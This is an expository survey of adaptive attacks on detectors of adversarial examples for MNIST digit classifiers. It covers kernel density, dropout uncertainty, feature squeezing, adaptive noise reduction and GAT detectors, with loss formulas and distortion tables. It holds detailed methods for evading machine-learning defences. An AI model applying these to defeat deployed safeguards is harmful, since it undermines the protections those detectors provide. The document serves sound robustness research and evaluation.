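Carlini and Wagner conjecture that kernel density works on MNIST because it acts like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training images most similar to it. The formula supports this, since a few nearby training images supply most of the score. An image labelled "1" therefore gets a high density only if its hidden representation lies close to those of some real 1s. A second network used as a detector has a decision boundary that the attacker can cross in much the same way as the classifier's.

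MNIST suits nearest-neighbour methods because digits of the same class look alike. *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (Wan et al., 2020) notes that variation within each MNIST class is small even at the level of pixels, so an ordinary network already forms compact groups far from its decision boundaries. To evade kernel density, an attacker has to move the image past the boundary towards the group on the far side. If the boundary lay halfway between two groups, the image would have to move about twice the distance to the boundary. Distances in a hidden layer do not translate directly into pixel distances, but a ratio close to 2 is consistent with this estimate.

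The attacker doesn't need the defender's data to find the far group. The white-box attack computed its density penalty from 100 randomly chosen training images. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who had none of the defender's images. They gave the defender 95 per cent of the training data and the attacker the remaining 5 per cent, which the attacker used to build a separate density estimate. The attack succeeded with the same distortion, so keeping the detector's reference images secret does not strengthen the defence.

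This attacker still had access to the classifier, which matters a great deal. Wan and colleagues made adversarial examples on a 32-layer network, with the density penalty included, and used them against a 56-layer network with its own kernel density detector. The detector separated them from natural digits with an AUC of 94.4 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent when the attacker had the 56-layer network itself. The two networks place digits differently in their hidden layers, so an image in a dense region for one can be in a sparse region for the other. But the attack keeps distortion small, and examples made that way often fail to transfer even without a detector. The result therefore does not show how much more distortion a determined transfer attacker would need.

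### Later attacks on kernel density

Later experiments with the same attack evaded kernel density on MNIST at about half the distortion. Pang and colleagues used a 32-layer residual network and reported the root-mean-square change per pixel on a 0-to-255 scale. Converted to L2 distortion on the 0-to-1 scale (multiplied by 28 and divided by 255), their figures are 0.95 for the ordinary attack and 1.88 for the density-aware attack. About 99 per cent of the examples reached the median training density.

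| Classifier | Study | Mean L2, no detector | Mean L2, density-aware attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Carlini and Wagner | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.86 |
| 32-layer network, ordinary training | Pang and colleagues | 0.95 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| 32-layer network, reverse cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues | 1.21 | 3.47 | 2.86 |

The absolute figure is lower because the classifier is weaker, not because the attack is better. The 32-layer network was already easy to fool without a detector, and adding the detector again roughly doubled the distortion needed. Carlini and Wagner had declined to test another detector on MNIST because it required this type of network, which they said overfits the dataset dramatically. Even with kernel density added, the 32-layer network takes less distortion to fool than Carlini and Wagner's undefended network. Pang and colleagues could not tell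 the adversarial digits from natural ones by eye at a distortion of 1.88.

Wan and colleagues repeated the attack on a 32-layer network with ordinary training. It succeeded on 98.8 per cent of digits at a mean L2 of about 2.02, if their figures use the same 0-to-255 scale. They don't report the distortion for an attack without the detector, so their result confirms the absolute size of the distortion but not the ratio between the two.

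Both groups also tried to make the density score harder to satisfy by changing how the classifier learns. The reverse cross-entropy of Pang and colleagues trains the network to spread its remaining probability evenly over the nine wrong digits. This confines natural digits to a narrow region of the last hidden layer, leaving a smaller region that an attacker must reach. The density-aware attack produced a mean distortion of 3.47, but 77 per cent of its examples fell short of the median density it was aiming for, so the mean mostly describes failed searches. Some of those examples could still pass a detector with a lower threshold, so the 77 per cent is not a detection rate.

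Wan and colleagues instead trained the network to gather each digit around its own centre in the hidden layer. The attack then succeeded on 68.1 per cent of digits, at a mean L2 of about 4.64 under the same assumption about scale. The paper gives an AUC of 84.9 per cent for these examples, which is hard to reconcile with the success rate. An example counts as a success only if its density reaches the training median, so it should look less suspicious than about half of natural digits. With 68.1 per cent successes, the AUC should be at most about 66 per cent. Their figures for reverse cross-entropy are also puzzling, because they list the same mean distortion as Pang and colleagues but a success rate of 86.9 per cent, where the earlier paper implies 23 per cent. Changes in training may well increase the distortion needed to evade kernel density, but these numbers are not enough to establish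 by how much.

The optimisation-based attack got past ordinary kernel density almost every time. Pang and colleagues also report that simpler iterative attacks could not fool any of their density detectors, even with extra loss terms aimed at the detector. Tests using only those simpler attacks would have made ordinary kernel density look secure against white-box attacks.

### Uncertainty from dropout

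Dropout removes hidden units at random at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. It is normally turned off after training, but Feinman and colleagues leave it on, run the same image through the network T times, and measure how much the outputs vary. This is based on earlier work showing that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which combines many possible functions and is uncertain where they disagree.

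If pᵢ is the list of ten probabilities from run i, the uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖pᵢ‖² − ‖ (1/T) Σ pᵢ ‖².

The dropout uncertainty U is the variance of each digit's probability across the runs, summed over the ten digits. It is zero if every run gives the same probabilities. Feinman and colleagues used 50 runs. Carlini and Wagner used 30, after finding that the number made little difference above 20. They rejected an image if U exceeded 0.02.

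An image passes that threshold only if the runs agree almost unanimously. If 29 runs assign probability 1 to the digit 1 and one run assigns probability 1 to the digit 7, U is 2 × (29/30) × (1/30), or about 0.064, and the detector rejects the image. Natural digits usually pass because they lie far from any decision boundary, so removing some hidden units does not change their classification. A minimum-distortion example lies just beyond the boundary of the full network. Each random removal shifts that boundary a little, so some runs classify the example as the original digit.

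At this threshold, the detector caught 96 per cent of examples from the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack, with a false alarm rate below 1 per cent. It caught 75 per cent of examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had not yet been adapted to evade the detector.

### A first attack that failed

Carlini and Wagner began their white-box attack with the construction that had worked against the separate detector network. They treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class with the value

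G(x)₁₁ = (1 + U(x) − τ) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ,

where τ is the threshold. As before, any image that G assigns to the target digit should also pass the detector. In practice the detector still caught 60 per cent of the examples, not much below the 75 per cent it had caught from an attacker who did not know it existed.

The formula was correct, but gradient descent could not use it. The detector computes U from probabilities, so no single value of c suits the whole search. The original attack avoids this scaling problem by using logits. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. A run that confidently answers "7" therefore contributes almost no gradient, even though the attacker has to change such runs.

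If Carlini and Wagner had stopped at that point, they would have concluded that dropout stops most white-box attacks. But a search can fail because its objective guides it poorly, even when an adversarial example lies nearby. Any extra distortion is then due to the attack rather than the defence.

### Fooling many networks at once

The attack that worked does not use U at all. Each random choice of missing units defines an ordinary network with fixed parameters. Carlini and Wagner sampled K such networks, with logits Z₁ to Z_K, and added up the usual margin penalties:

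ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ max( max{Zⱼ(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zⱼ(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

If enough sampled networks label the image t, a newly sampled one very probably will too, so the runs will agree. Every term in the loss uses logits, which keeps the gradients on a workable scale. With κ = 0, a network that already labels the image t adds nothing to the loss, so the search works only on the networks that still give another label.

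Agreement on the label does not quite guarantee low uncertainty. If half the runs give the target t a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.55, with the remainder going to one other digit, all of them predict t but U is about 0.10. An attacker can deal with this by requiring a larger margin, which increases the distortion. The attack fooled the defence on 98 per cent of digits at a mean L2 distortion of 3.68. The distortion ratio is 1.80, and the mean distortion is equivalent to flipping 13 or 14 pixels, or changing every pixel by about 0.13.

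*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a general form of this approach, called expectation over transformation, for attacking defences that randomly alter the input before classifying it. The attacker optimises the average result over the random alterations. The gradient of that average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from fresh samples at each step. Averaging over randomly thinned networks works the same way, and it removes the apparent protection that comes from the gradient changing direction on every run.

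### The cost of transfer

An image that fools many random versions of one network has a good chance of fooling a different network. To test this, Carlini and Wagner repeated their split-data transfer test with two dropout networks. At the white-box attack's mean distortion of 3.68, 90 per cent of the examples transferred. Increasing the mean distortion by 15 per cent, to 4.23, raised the rate to 98 per cent.

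They regard this small gap as a success for the defence, because dropout made white-box attacks nearly as hard as transfer attacks. But transfer between undefended networks, at the same 98 per cent success rate, took a mean distortion of 5.1, which is more than the 4.23 needed with dropout. This is probably because an attack on many sampled networks finds transferable examples more efficiently than one that only seeks higher confidence on a single network. Dropout itself almost certainly did not make transfer easier. If so, 5.1 overstates the distortion needed for transfer between undefended networks, and an attacker who lacks the defender's parameters may need little or no extra distortion when the defender adds dropout.

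Later work found other weaknesses in dropout uncertainty, but no way to evade it with a smaller change to a digit. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) maps the uncertainty of a dropout network trained on MNIST and finds gaps where uncertainty is low although a full Bayesian model would be unsure. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a search of such gaps for points far from any training image. Some of the resulting images were meaningless, yet the network classified them with high confidence, so low uncertainty does not mean that an input is a real digit. Combining several independently trained dropout networks closed some of the gaps. The images from the search are not small changes to a real digit, so they do not lower the 3.68 distortion figure.

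A more direct attack constrains the uncertainty itself. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an attack that raises the network's confidence in the wrong class above 95 per cent while keeping uncertainty no higher than for the original image. The resulting image would pass the dropout test whenever the original did, provided the attacker and the detector measured uncertainty the same way.

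### Which detector cost more

Carlini and Wagner contradict themselves on which of the two detectors was harder to evade on MNIST. They say that evading dropout required the largest distortion of any defence they tested, at 3.68, but they report 3.81 for kernel density and later call it the most effective defence on this dataset. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, repeats the claim that dropout required the most distortion.

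The two figures differ by only 3.5 per cent, which is well within the error of the attacks. They also correspond to different false alarm rates. The attack on kernel density aimed for the median density, which half of natural digits fail to reach, whereas the dropout threshold of 0.02 rejected fewer than 1 per cent of them. At equal false alarm rates the kernel density figure could only fall, so evading dropout may well have required more distortion.

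## Feature squeezing and combinations of detectors

Li and Li used the classifier's prediction for a blurred image in place of its prediction for the original. The detector in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) instead compares the classifier's predictions for the original image and for simplified copies of it, and rejects the image if they differ too much. It needs no adversarial examples for training and leaves the classifier unchanged.

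On MNIST, feature squeezing uses two simplifications, called squeezers. One rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, with a cutoff of 0.5. The other is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the larger of the two middle values in a 2 by 2 square. Accuracy on natural digits fell only from 99.43 per cent to 99.33 with rounding and 99.28 with the median filter. The score for each squeezer is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's ten probabilities for the original image and its ten for the squeezed image, which can range from 0 to 2. The joint detector uses the larger score.

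Suppose an attacker raises the background of a 7 from 0 to 0.2 and lowers the strokes from 1 to 0.8. The classifier now gives "1" a probability of 0.95 and "7" a probability of 0.05. Rounding restores every pixel to its original value, and the classifier returns to 0.99 for "7" and 0.01 for "1". The score is |0.95 − 0.01| + |0.05 − 0.99| = 1.88, so the detector rejects the image.

If the attacker instead flips isolated background pixels from 0 to 1, rounding does not change them, but the median filter removes them because a square with three 0s and one 1 has a median of 0. Two bright pixels side by side remain, since the filter outputs 1 for a square with two 0s and two 1s. Rounding alone detected about 56 per cent of successful examples from the L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the two squeezers together detected 91 to 94 per cent.

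Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0029, aiming for a false alarm rate below 5 per cent. The joint detector caught 98.15 per cent of successful adversarial examples from attacks not designed to evade it, and rejected 3.98 per cent of natural digits. A score of 0.0029 means only 0.00145 of the probability has moved between labels. To pass, an adversarial image must get almost exactly the same prediction in all three versions. The simplest way is to make the classifier nearly certain of the target label each time. If the target's logit leads every other logit by at least 9 in all three versions, no score can exceed the threshold.

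### Attacks on one squeezer and on both

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues attacked the squeezers separately and then together, using about 100 MNIST digits and counting any wrong label as a success. They built the median filter into the network and used gradients as usual. Rounding is harder to attack because a small change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero. They therefore attacked the ordinary classifier from several random starting points, checked at each step whether the rounded image was also misclassified, and kept the successful image closest to the original.

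The search against the joint detector followed gradients through only the original and median-filtered versions. It kept images that scored below 0.3076, the threshold in an earlier version of the defence. The attacks in this table succeeded on every digit, except those against two-bit rounding, which succeeded on 99 per cent.

| Defence | Mean L2 without | Mean L2 with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
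| Rounding to one bit | 1.38 | 3.86 | 2.80 |
| Rounding to two bits | 1.38 | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 | 1.38 | 1.57 | 1.14 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Median filter, 5 by 5 | 1.38 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| One-bit rounding and 2 by 2 median filter, joint detector | 1.38 | 4.76 | 3.45 |

The larger median filters made the digits easier to attack because the filter was part of the classifier, which had to work from a degraded image. A detector added to an unchanged classifier can't have that effect. The ratio of 3.45 for the joint detector is higher than any that Carlini and Wagner found. The distortion of 4.76 is also well above the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner say people begin to notice the changes, although He et al. call it "still very small".

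Other results from Xu and colleagues show that the figure for one-bit rounding is too high. They used the L0 attack to make the classifier read each digit as the next one up, and it still misread every example after rounding. The attack changed 37 pixels per image on average. Moving a pixel across the cutoff takes a change of at most about 0.5, so an attacker could produce the same rounded images with a mean L2 distortion of at most 0.5 × √37, or about 3.0. That is well below 3.86, even though a fixed target label makes the attack harder.

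Xu and colleagues ran the joint attack against their own classifier with the stricter threshold of 0.0029. It succeeded on 68 per cent of digits when any wrong label counted, 44 per cent when the target was the next digit, and 24 per cent when it was the least likely one. The mean L2 distortions were 2.80, 4.14 and 4.67, but these include only successful attacks, which were probably on the easier digits.

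When Xu and colleagues also capped the change to each pixel at 0.3, the success rates fell to 1 per cent for any wrong label and zero for the two targets. That cap especially favours rounding, because only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can then cross the cutoff.

They also tried randomly varying the cutoff around 0.5, which reduced the attack's success at producing any wrong label from 68 to 17 per cent. An attack that allowed for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 raised it again to 46.5 per cent, but the mean distortion rose from 2.80 to 3.63. Researchers still propose unpredictable rounding. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) round pixel values up or down to a prime number according to secret bits, and list feature squeezing among the methods that detector-aware attackers routinely bypass.

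### Why the costs of detectors need not add up

With two detectors, the attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels and both detectors accept. The minimum distortion is at least the larger of the minimums for evading each detector alone. It equals the larger one if the nearest mislabeled image that passes the stronger detector also passes the weaker one.

L2 distortions don't simply add up, even when each detector requires a separate change. Suppose that fooling the classifier takes a distortion of 2, and evading each detector takes an extra change of length 1 in a different set of pixels. The total is √(4 + 1) = 2.24 with one detector and √(4 + 1 + 1) = 2.45 with two. The distortion rises much more only if evading one detector makes it harder to evade the other. Xu and colleagues chose their squeezers with something like this in mind, since rounding removes small changes and the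 median filter removes isolated large ones. In the attacks by He and colleagues, evading the joint detector still took only 23 per cent more distortion than evading rounding alone.

Combining detectors also raises the false-alarm rate. To keep that rate under 5 per cent, Xu and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.0005 for rounding alone but 0.0029 for the joint detector, so the rounding test became less sensitive when they added the median filter.

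He and colleagues found a smaller increase in distortion for an ensemble of specialists, a defence proposed by Abbasi and Gagné. For each digit, the defence trains one network on the digits most often confused with it under attack, and another on the remaining digits. A general classifier brings the total to 21 networks. If the relevant networks disagree, the system averages all their outputs, which lowers its confidence. It can then reject images with low confidence.

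The attack summed the margin penalties of every network that could output the target label. It succeeded on all the digits at a mean L2 distortion of 3.87, compared with 3.65 for high-confidence examples against a single network. Part of this 6 per cent increase may come from the confidence requirement, which was slightly stricter for the ensemble. Requiring high confidence adds far more distortion than the ensemble does, since ordinary targeted attacks on an undefended network need only about 2. When the target was one of the commonly confused digits that the specialists were designed for, the mean was 3.06.

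He and colleagues tested a combination of unrelated detectors only on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, so there is no MNIST figure. They combined Gong and colleagues' separate network, a similar network that reads the classifier's hidden layers, and a kernel density detector, and rejected an image if any of the three did. The mean L2 distortion rose from 0.11 to 0.18, about 60 per cent. They say this is nearly as low as the distortion for the strongest detector alone.

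Examples made to fool one detector often fooled the others too. Those made against Gong and colleagues' detector also passed kernel density 96 per cent of the time and the hidden-layer detector 43 per cent. Examples made against kernel density passed each of the other two only about a fifth of the time. The order would probably differ on MNIST, where kernel density required far more distortion than a separate network.

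### Higher confidence and sparser changes

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded the joint MNIST detector by attacking the classifier alone and raising the confidence setting κ. They then tested the resulting examples on the detector at its strict threshold. Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10 in their tests.

One of the attacks was the ordinary L2 attack. The other was the elastic-net attack that Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, had developed. It minimises

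c · ℓ(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²,

where ℓ is the same margin penalty and β sets the weight of the L1 distortion. With β = 0 this is the L2 attack. The squared term favours spreading a change out, because changing ten pixels by 0.1 costs 0.1 while changing one pixel by 1 costs 1. Under L1 both cost 1, so spreading brings no saving. At each step, the attack resets every pixel whose change is no larger than β and pulls the others back by β, which leaves fewer but larger changes.

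On an undefended MNIST network with random target labels, setting β to 0.01 reduced the mean L1 distortion from 22.6 to 13.6 but raised the mean L2 distortion from 1.95 to 2.40 and the mean L∞ distortion from 0.51 to 0.85.

Sharma and Chen used the same β against the joint detector. These are their results for 100 digits when any wrong label counts:

| Attack | κ | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
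| L2 | 10 | 0% | 21.05 | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| L2 | 20 | 15% | 27.21 | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| L2 | 30 | 64% | 34.30 | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| L2 | 40 | 87% | 42.04 | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| Elastic-net | 10 | 24% | 11.44 | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| Elastic-net | 20 | 80% | 15.26 | 2.77 | 0.92 |
| Elastic-net | 30 | 95% | 20.17 | 3.26 | 0.96 |
| Elastic-net | 40 | 97% | 26.50 | 3.80 | 0.97 |

The first row reports distortions even though no example passed the detector, so the averages must include examples that fooled only the classifier. At κ = 10 the classifier's confidence on the unsqueezed image is close to 100%, but squeezing undoes enough of the adversarial change to alter the prediction. A higher κ leaves some margin after squeezing.

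The elastic-net attack does better even when distortion is measured in L2. It reached 95 per cent success at a mean L2 distortion of 3.26, while the L2 attack reached 87 per cent at 3.59. The L2 attack minimises the L2 change needed to fool the classifier, and much of that change is small enough for rounding to remove. Large changes to a few pixels are more likely to survive rounding, and the median filter doesn't remove them all.

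These results also cast doubt on the 3.45 ratio for the joint detector. An attack that ignored the detector evaded it on nearly every digit with a mean distortion of 3.26, even though the threshold was much stricter than the one He and colleagues used when they measured 4.76. Dividing 3.26 by their baseline of 1.38 gives a ratio of about 2.4, and an attack aimed at the detector might lower it further.

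Sharma and Chen judged the visual distortion in the elastic-net examples to be minimal, though more apparent with a fixed target label. They did not test this with human observers. They also ran an iterative form of the fast gradient sign method, which changes pixels by equal amounts at each step. When allowed large enough changes, it fooled the classifier and detector on every digit if any wrong label counted as success, but the examples were clearly distorted. The mean L2 distortion was 10.17, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.36. The L1 distortion was 196, nearly ten times that of the elastic-net attack at κ = 30.

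### How the cost depends on the measure

The baseline for each attack is Chen and colleagues' result for the easiest target label on an undefended network of the same design. The ratios are approximate because they combine two experiments and because the attacks did not always evade the detector.

| Attack on the joint detector | Success | L1 ratio | L2 ratio | L∞ ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, κ = 40 | 87% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
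| Elastic-net, κ = 30 | 95% | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The same detector can therefore appear to triple the distortion or raise it by 40 per cent. The elastic-net attack has a low L∞ ratio because its largest pixel changes already average 0.67 without a detector.

Rounding is a much greater obstacle for an attacker trying to keep L∞ low. The 2016 Carlini–Wagner attack needed a mean L∞ distortion of only 0.13 for the easiest target, but a pixel that starts at 0 or 1 has to change by about 0.5 before its rounded value changes. Grey pixels at the edges of strokes need less. A test with an L∞ budget of 0.3 could therefore make feature squeezing look almost unbreakable, even though an attacker who can change a few pixels completely could evade it with changes that still look slight.

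*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the success of MagNet, which detects adversarial examples by reconstructing the image, similarly depends on which distortion measure the attack minimises. On MNIST, MagNet stopped L2 examples but not elastic-net ones, even though the attacker did not adapt the attack to the defence.

### Adaptive noise reduction

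The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) filters each image and rejects it if this changes its label. How strongly the filter simplifies an image depends on the image's entropy, a measure of how varied its grey levels are. If pᵢ is the share of pixels at grey level i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The filter reduces the image to two grey levels if the entropy is below 4 bits, four if it is between 4 and 5, and six, with added smoothing, if it is above 5.

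Digits have low entropy because most of their pixels are empty, so on MNIST this detector is close to one-bit rounding with a simpler test. It detected 98.89 per cent of ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples, with a false alarm rate of 0.9 per cent.

To test their detector against an attacker who knows about it, Liang and colleagues changed the L2 attack so that it accepted an image only if the classifier gave the same wrong label before and after filtering. The modified attack succeeded on 67.37 per cent of 1,000 MNIST images. They compared this with success rates of 98 to 100 per cent against several earlier detectors, and concluded that their method makes attacks harder.

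The test shows that an attacker can evade the detector on at least two-thirds of digits, but not that the other third are safe. The attack had no distortion limit, so an attacker could replace the 7 with a real 1, which would nearly always keep its label after filtering. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats any unlimited attack that succeeds less than 100 per cent of the time as one that needs improving. The same applies to the 68 per cent success rate that Xu and colleagues reported, and Sharma and Chen later reached 97 per cent against that detector.

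The attack probably failed in these cases because it checked the label after filtering but had no gradient to guide it towards passing the check. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a way round this, in which the attacker applies the real rounding to compute the prediction but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. This gradient is only approximate, but it is usually good enough over many steps because the rounded image resembles the original.

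The attacker also controls the image's entropy. Spreading the empty background of a typical digit evenly over the 16 darkest of the 256 grey levels would raise the entropy above 4 bits, at an L2 distortion of less than 1. The filter would then use four grey levels instead of two. Getting past four-level rounding took He and colleagues a mean distortion of only 1.69, compared with 3.86 for two levels. The attack that Liang and colleagues describe does not use this method.

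Liang and colleagues did not report how much distortion their successful examples needed, so their test gives no distortion ratio. *Learning to Verify* (2026) says a credible evaluation should attack the detector directly, verify the limits on the perturbation and report the attack's success rate. Liang and colleagues attacked the detector directly and reported a success rate of 67.37 per cent, but without a perturbation limit or a distortion figure, the successes could include images altered so heavily that a person would no longer see the original digit.

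## Detectors trained against detector-aware attacks

Gong and colleagues trained their detector on a fixed set of adversarial examples made to fool the classifier. An attacker who took the detector into account evaded it with 13 per cent more distortion. An obvious response is to train the detector on attacks aimed at the detector itself, generating new ones as it learns. Mądry and colleagues had already trained classifiers this way. In 2017 Metzen and colleagues proposed the same training for a detector that takes its input from a classifier's hidden layers. But Carlini and Wagner evaded a version that had only ordinary training, using 34 per cent more distortion on colour images.

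*GAT* (Yin, Kolouri and Rohde, 2019) built ten such detectors for MNIST, one for each digit. The classifier labels an image, and the detector for that label then accepts or rejects it. The detector for 1, for example, has to distinguish real 1s from altered images of other digits. Tramèr and colleagues call the method asymmetrical adversarial training, because training perturbs only the images that a detector should reject.

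### The training objective

Let d_k(x) be the probability, according to the detector for digit k, that x is a natural member of class k. With p = d_k(x), the training loss is L(p, 1) = −log p for images the detector should accept and L(p, 0) = −log(1 − p) for those it should reject. If the detector for 1 gives an altered 7 a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.3. At 0.1, the loss is 0.105.

Each image goes to exactly one detector, so the number of correct decisions by the whole system is the sum of the correct decisions by the ten detectors. Yin and colleagues can therefore train each detector separately. The simplest objective for detector k uses a fixed set of adversarial examples x′ that the classifier f labels k, and minimises

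E[ L(d_k(x′), 0) ] + E[ L(d_k(x), 1) ],

where E is an average and x ranges over the natural digits that f labels k. This is Gong and colleagues' approach, restricted to one label, and it has the same weakness. To prepare the detector for an attacker who knows about it, Yin and colleagues replace the fixed examples with the worst perturbation available to the attacker. The first term becomes

E[ max L(d_k(x + δ), 0) over all δ in S with f(x + δ) = k ],

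where x now ranges over digits of other classes and S is the set of perturbations within the distortion budget. The condition f(x + δ) = k is there because an image reaches detector k only if the classifier labels it k. It also makes the maximum awkward to compute, since the search has to fool the detector while keeping the classifier's label at k.

Yin and colleagues drop the condition. The maximum is then over a larger set, which contains every perturbation in the original one, so it can't be smaller:

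max L over δ in S with f(x + δ) = k ≤ max L over δ in S.

Reducing the right-hand side therefore also limits the left-hand side. Suppose the detector for 1 gives a probability of at most 0.3, a loss of 0.36, to any allowed change to a 7 that the classifier reads as a 1. It gives 0.6, a loss of 0.92, to another allowed change that the classifier still reads as a 7. If training lowers the highest probability across all allowed changes to 0.1, the images read as a 1 also score at most 0.1. The drawback is that the detector must also learn to reject images that would never reach it.

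The classifier still decides which digits count as members of class k. It labels nearly all its training digits correctly, so Yin and colleagues use the true labels instead. The final objective is

E[ max L(d_k(x + δ), 0) over δ in S ] + E[ L(d_k(x), 1) ],

with x drawn from the other nine digits in the first term and from digit k in the second. The classifier no longer appears anywhere in it, so the same ten detectors can work with any classifier, or with none.

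The inequality is exact, but training can only estimate the maximum. Yin and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which may not find the worst perturbation, so the loss they reduce may be lower than the true maximum. That loss also covers only the training digits. The abstract of the 2020 conference version of *GAT* claimed a "performance guarantee" against attackers with a limited budget. The later version instead makes the experimental claim that the method can withstand such attacks.

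For MNIST they trained four sets of ten detectors. Two sets used L∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.5, and two used L2 budgets of 2.5 and 5.0. Every detector was a small convolutional network with the same design Mądry and colleagues had used, and each training step included an attack of 100 or 200 steps on the current detector.

### With and without a classifier

The system described so far, which uses a separate classifier, is the integrated version. In the generative version, the detectors also choose the label. Let h_k(x) be the logit of detector k, which is high when d_k(x) is close to 1. This version labels x with the digit whose detector has the highest logit, and rejects x if that logit is below a threshold T.

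The name comes from an interpretation of the detectors as models of what each digit looks like. If the density of images in class k is

p(x | k) = exp(h_k(x)) / C_k,

where C_k is a constant that makes the density integrate to 1, then the most probable class is the one with the highest h_k(x), provided that all the C_k are equal and all digits are equally common. Nobody can compute the C_k, so Yin and colleagues assume that they are equal. The labels do not depend on this assumption, because picking the highest of ten one-against-the-rest scores is an ordinary way to classify and gives the same answer.

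Suppose an attacker wants a 7 read as a 1, and the threshold is 3.6, the value Yin and colleagues list for MNIST, which corresponds to a probability of 0.973. Both versions require h₁ to reach 3.6. The integrated version also requires the classifier to output 1, while the generative version requires h₁ to exceed h₇. The classifier condition adds little because an ordinary classifier is easy to fool, but h₇ may still be high for an altered 7, which would make the generative version harder to attack. This is probably why the generative version did better in Yin and colleagues' tests when each version faced the most effective attack they had for it.

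The integrated version adds a detector to an unchanged classifier, so it can't reduce the minimum distortion needed to attack any digit. The generative version replaces the classifier, so it doesn't have this guarantee, and any gain has to be shown by measurement.

### Longer attacks on single detectors

Yin and colleagues count natural inputs as positives, contrary to the usual practice for detectors. Their true positive rate is the share of natural digits that the system accepts, so a rate of 0.95 means a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Their false positive rate is the share of perturbed digits that are both misclassified and accepted. A false positive rate of 1.0 therefore means that the attack succeeded on every digit, whereas under the usual convention it would mean that the detector rejected every natural digit.

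They first tested the detectors one at a time, using AUC to measure how well each one separated natural digits of its own class from attacked digits of other classes. The table gives results for the 0 and 1 detectors, with attacks limited to the same budget as in training. The longer attacks took 2,000 steps, ten times as many as the shorter ones, and each step was half the size.

| Training budget | Digit 0, 200 steps | Digit 0, 2,000 steps | Digit 1, 200 steps | Digit 1, 2,000 steps |
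|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 0.3 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |
| L∞ 0.5 | 0.9983 | 0.9980 | 0.9987 | 0.9986 |
| L2 2.5 | 0.9996 | 0.9993 | 0.9997 | 0.9990 |
| L2 5.0 | 0.9958 | 0.9953 | 0.9999 | 0.9992 |

Every AUC is above 0.995, and the extra steps hardly matter. Restarting the attack from 50 random points also made little difference. Normalising the gradient worked slightly better, reducing the AUC to 0.992 for the digit-0 detector trained at an L2 budget of 5.0.

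Detectors for other digits performed worse. The digit 9 detector had the lowest AUC of the ten in both sets, with 0.994 when trained and attacked at L∞ 0.3 and 0.977 when trained and attacked at 0.5. This may be because 4s and 7s need relatively little change to look like 9s.

These scores also make the full system look safer than it is. An attacker who will settle for any wrong label can choose which of nine detectors to fool. If each detector accepted 1 per cent of the digits altered to fool it, up to 9 per cent of digits could get past at least one. AUC also averages over all thresholds, including ones that no defender would use.

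Still, stability under longer attacks is good evidence that the detectors had not merely learned the traces of one attack, as Gong and colleagues' detector probably had. Yin and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that training against a poor detector-aware attack can cause that failure. They trained two detectors at the same budget, using attack steps of 1.0 for one and 0.5 for the other, on the 0-to-255 scale. The detector trained with steps of 1.0 had an AUC of 0.997 against an attack with steps of 0.5, but only 0.885 against one with steps of 0.1. The other detector scored 0.987 and 0.989 in the same two tests.

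### Attacks on the full system

For the integrated version, Yin and colleagues needed an attack that fools classifier and detectors together. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the system caught every example from an attacker who ignored the detectors. They then tried the construction that had worked for Carlini and Wagner, which treats "adversarial" as an eleventh class. With y as the true digit and Z as the classifier's logits, its logit was

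G(x)₁₁ = (1 − max{h_j(x) : j ≠ y}) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ.

This attack tended to get stuck. The classifier's label kept switching between right and wrong while the detector scores stayed far below zero.

The formula suggests a reason. Suppose the highest score from a wrong-class detector is −20, so the factor in brackets is 21. When a wrong digit has the highest logit, Z, the loss is 21Z − Z = 20Z, and the search can reduce it by lowering Z. If this continues for long enough, the true digit has the highest logit again. Lowering the true digit's logit then reduces the loss, and the label flips back. Carlini and Wagner had used the construction on a detector that they could evade with a small change to the image. Here the detector's score starts much further from the threshold, and much of the search goes into raising and lowering the classifier's logits.

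Yin and colleagues replaced the earlier attack with a two-stage one, which was much more effective. While the classifier still gives the true label, the attack targets only the classifier. Once the label is wrong, the attack raises the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. The generative version has no separate classifier, so the attack needs only the second stage, which maximises max{h_i(x′) : i ≠ y}.

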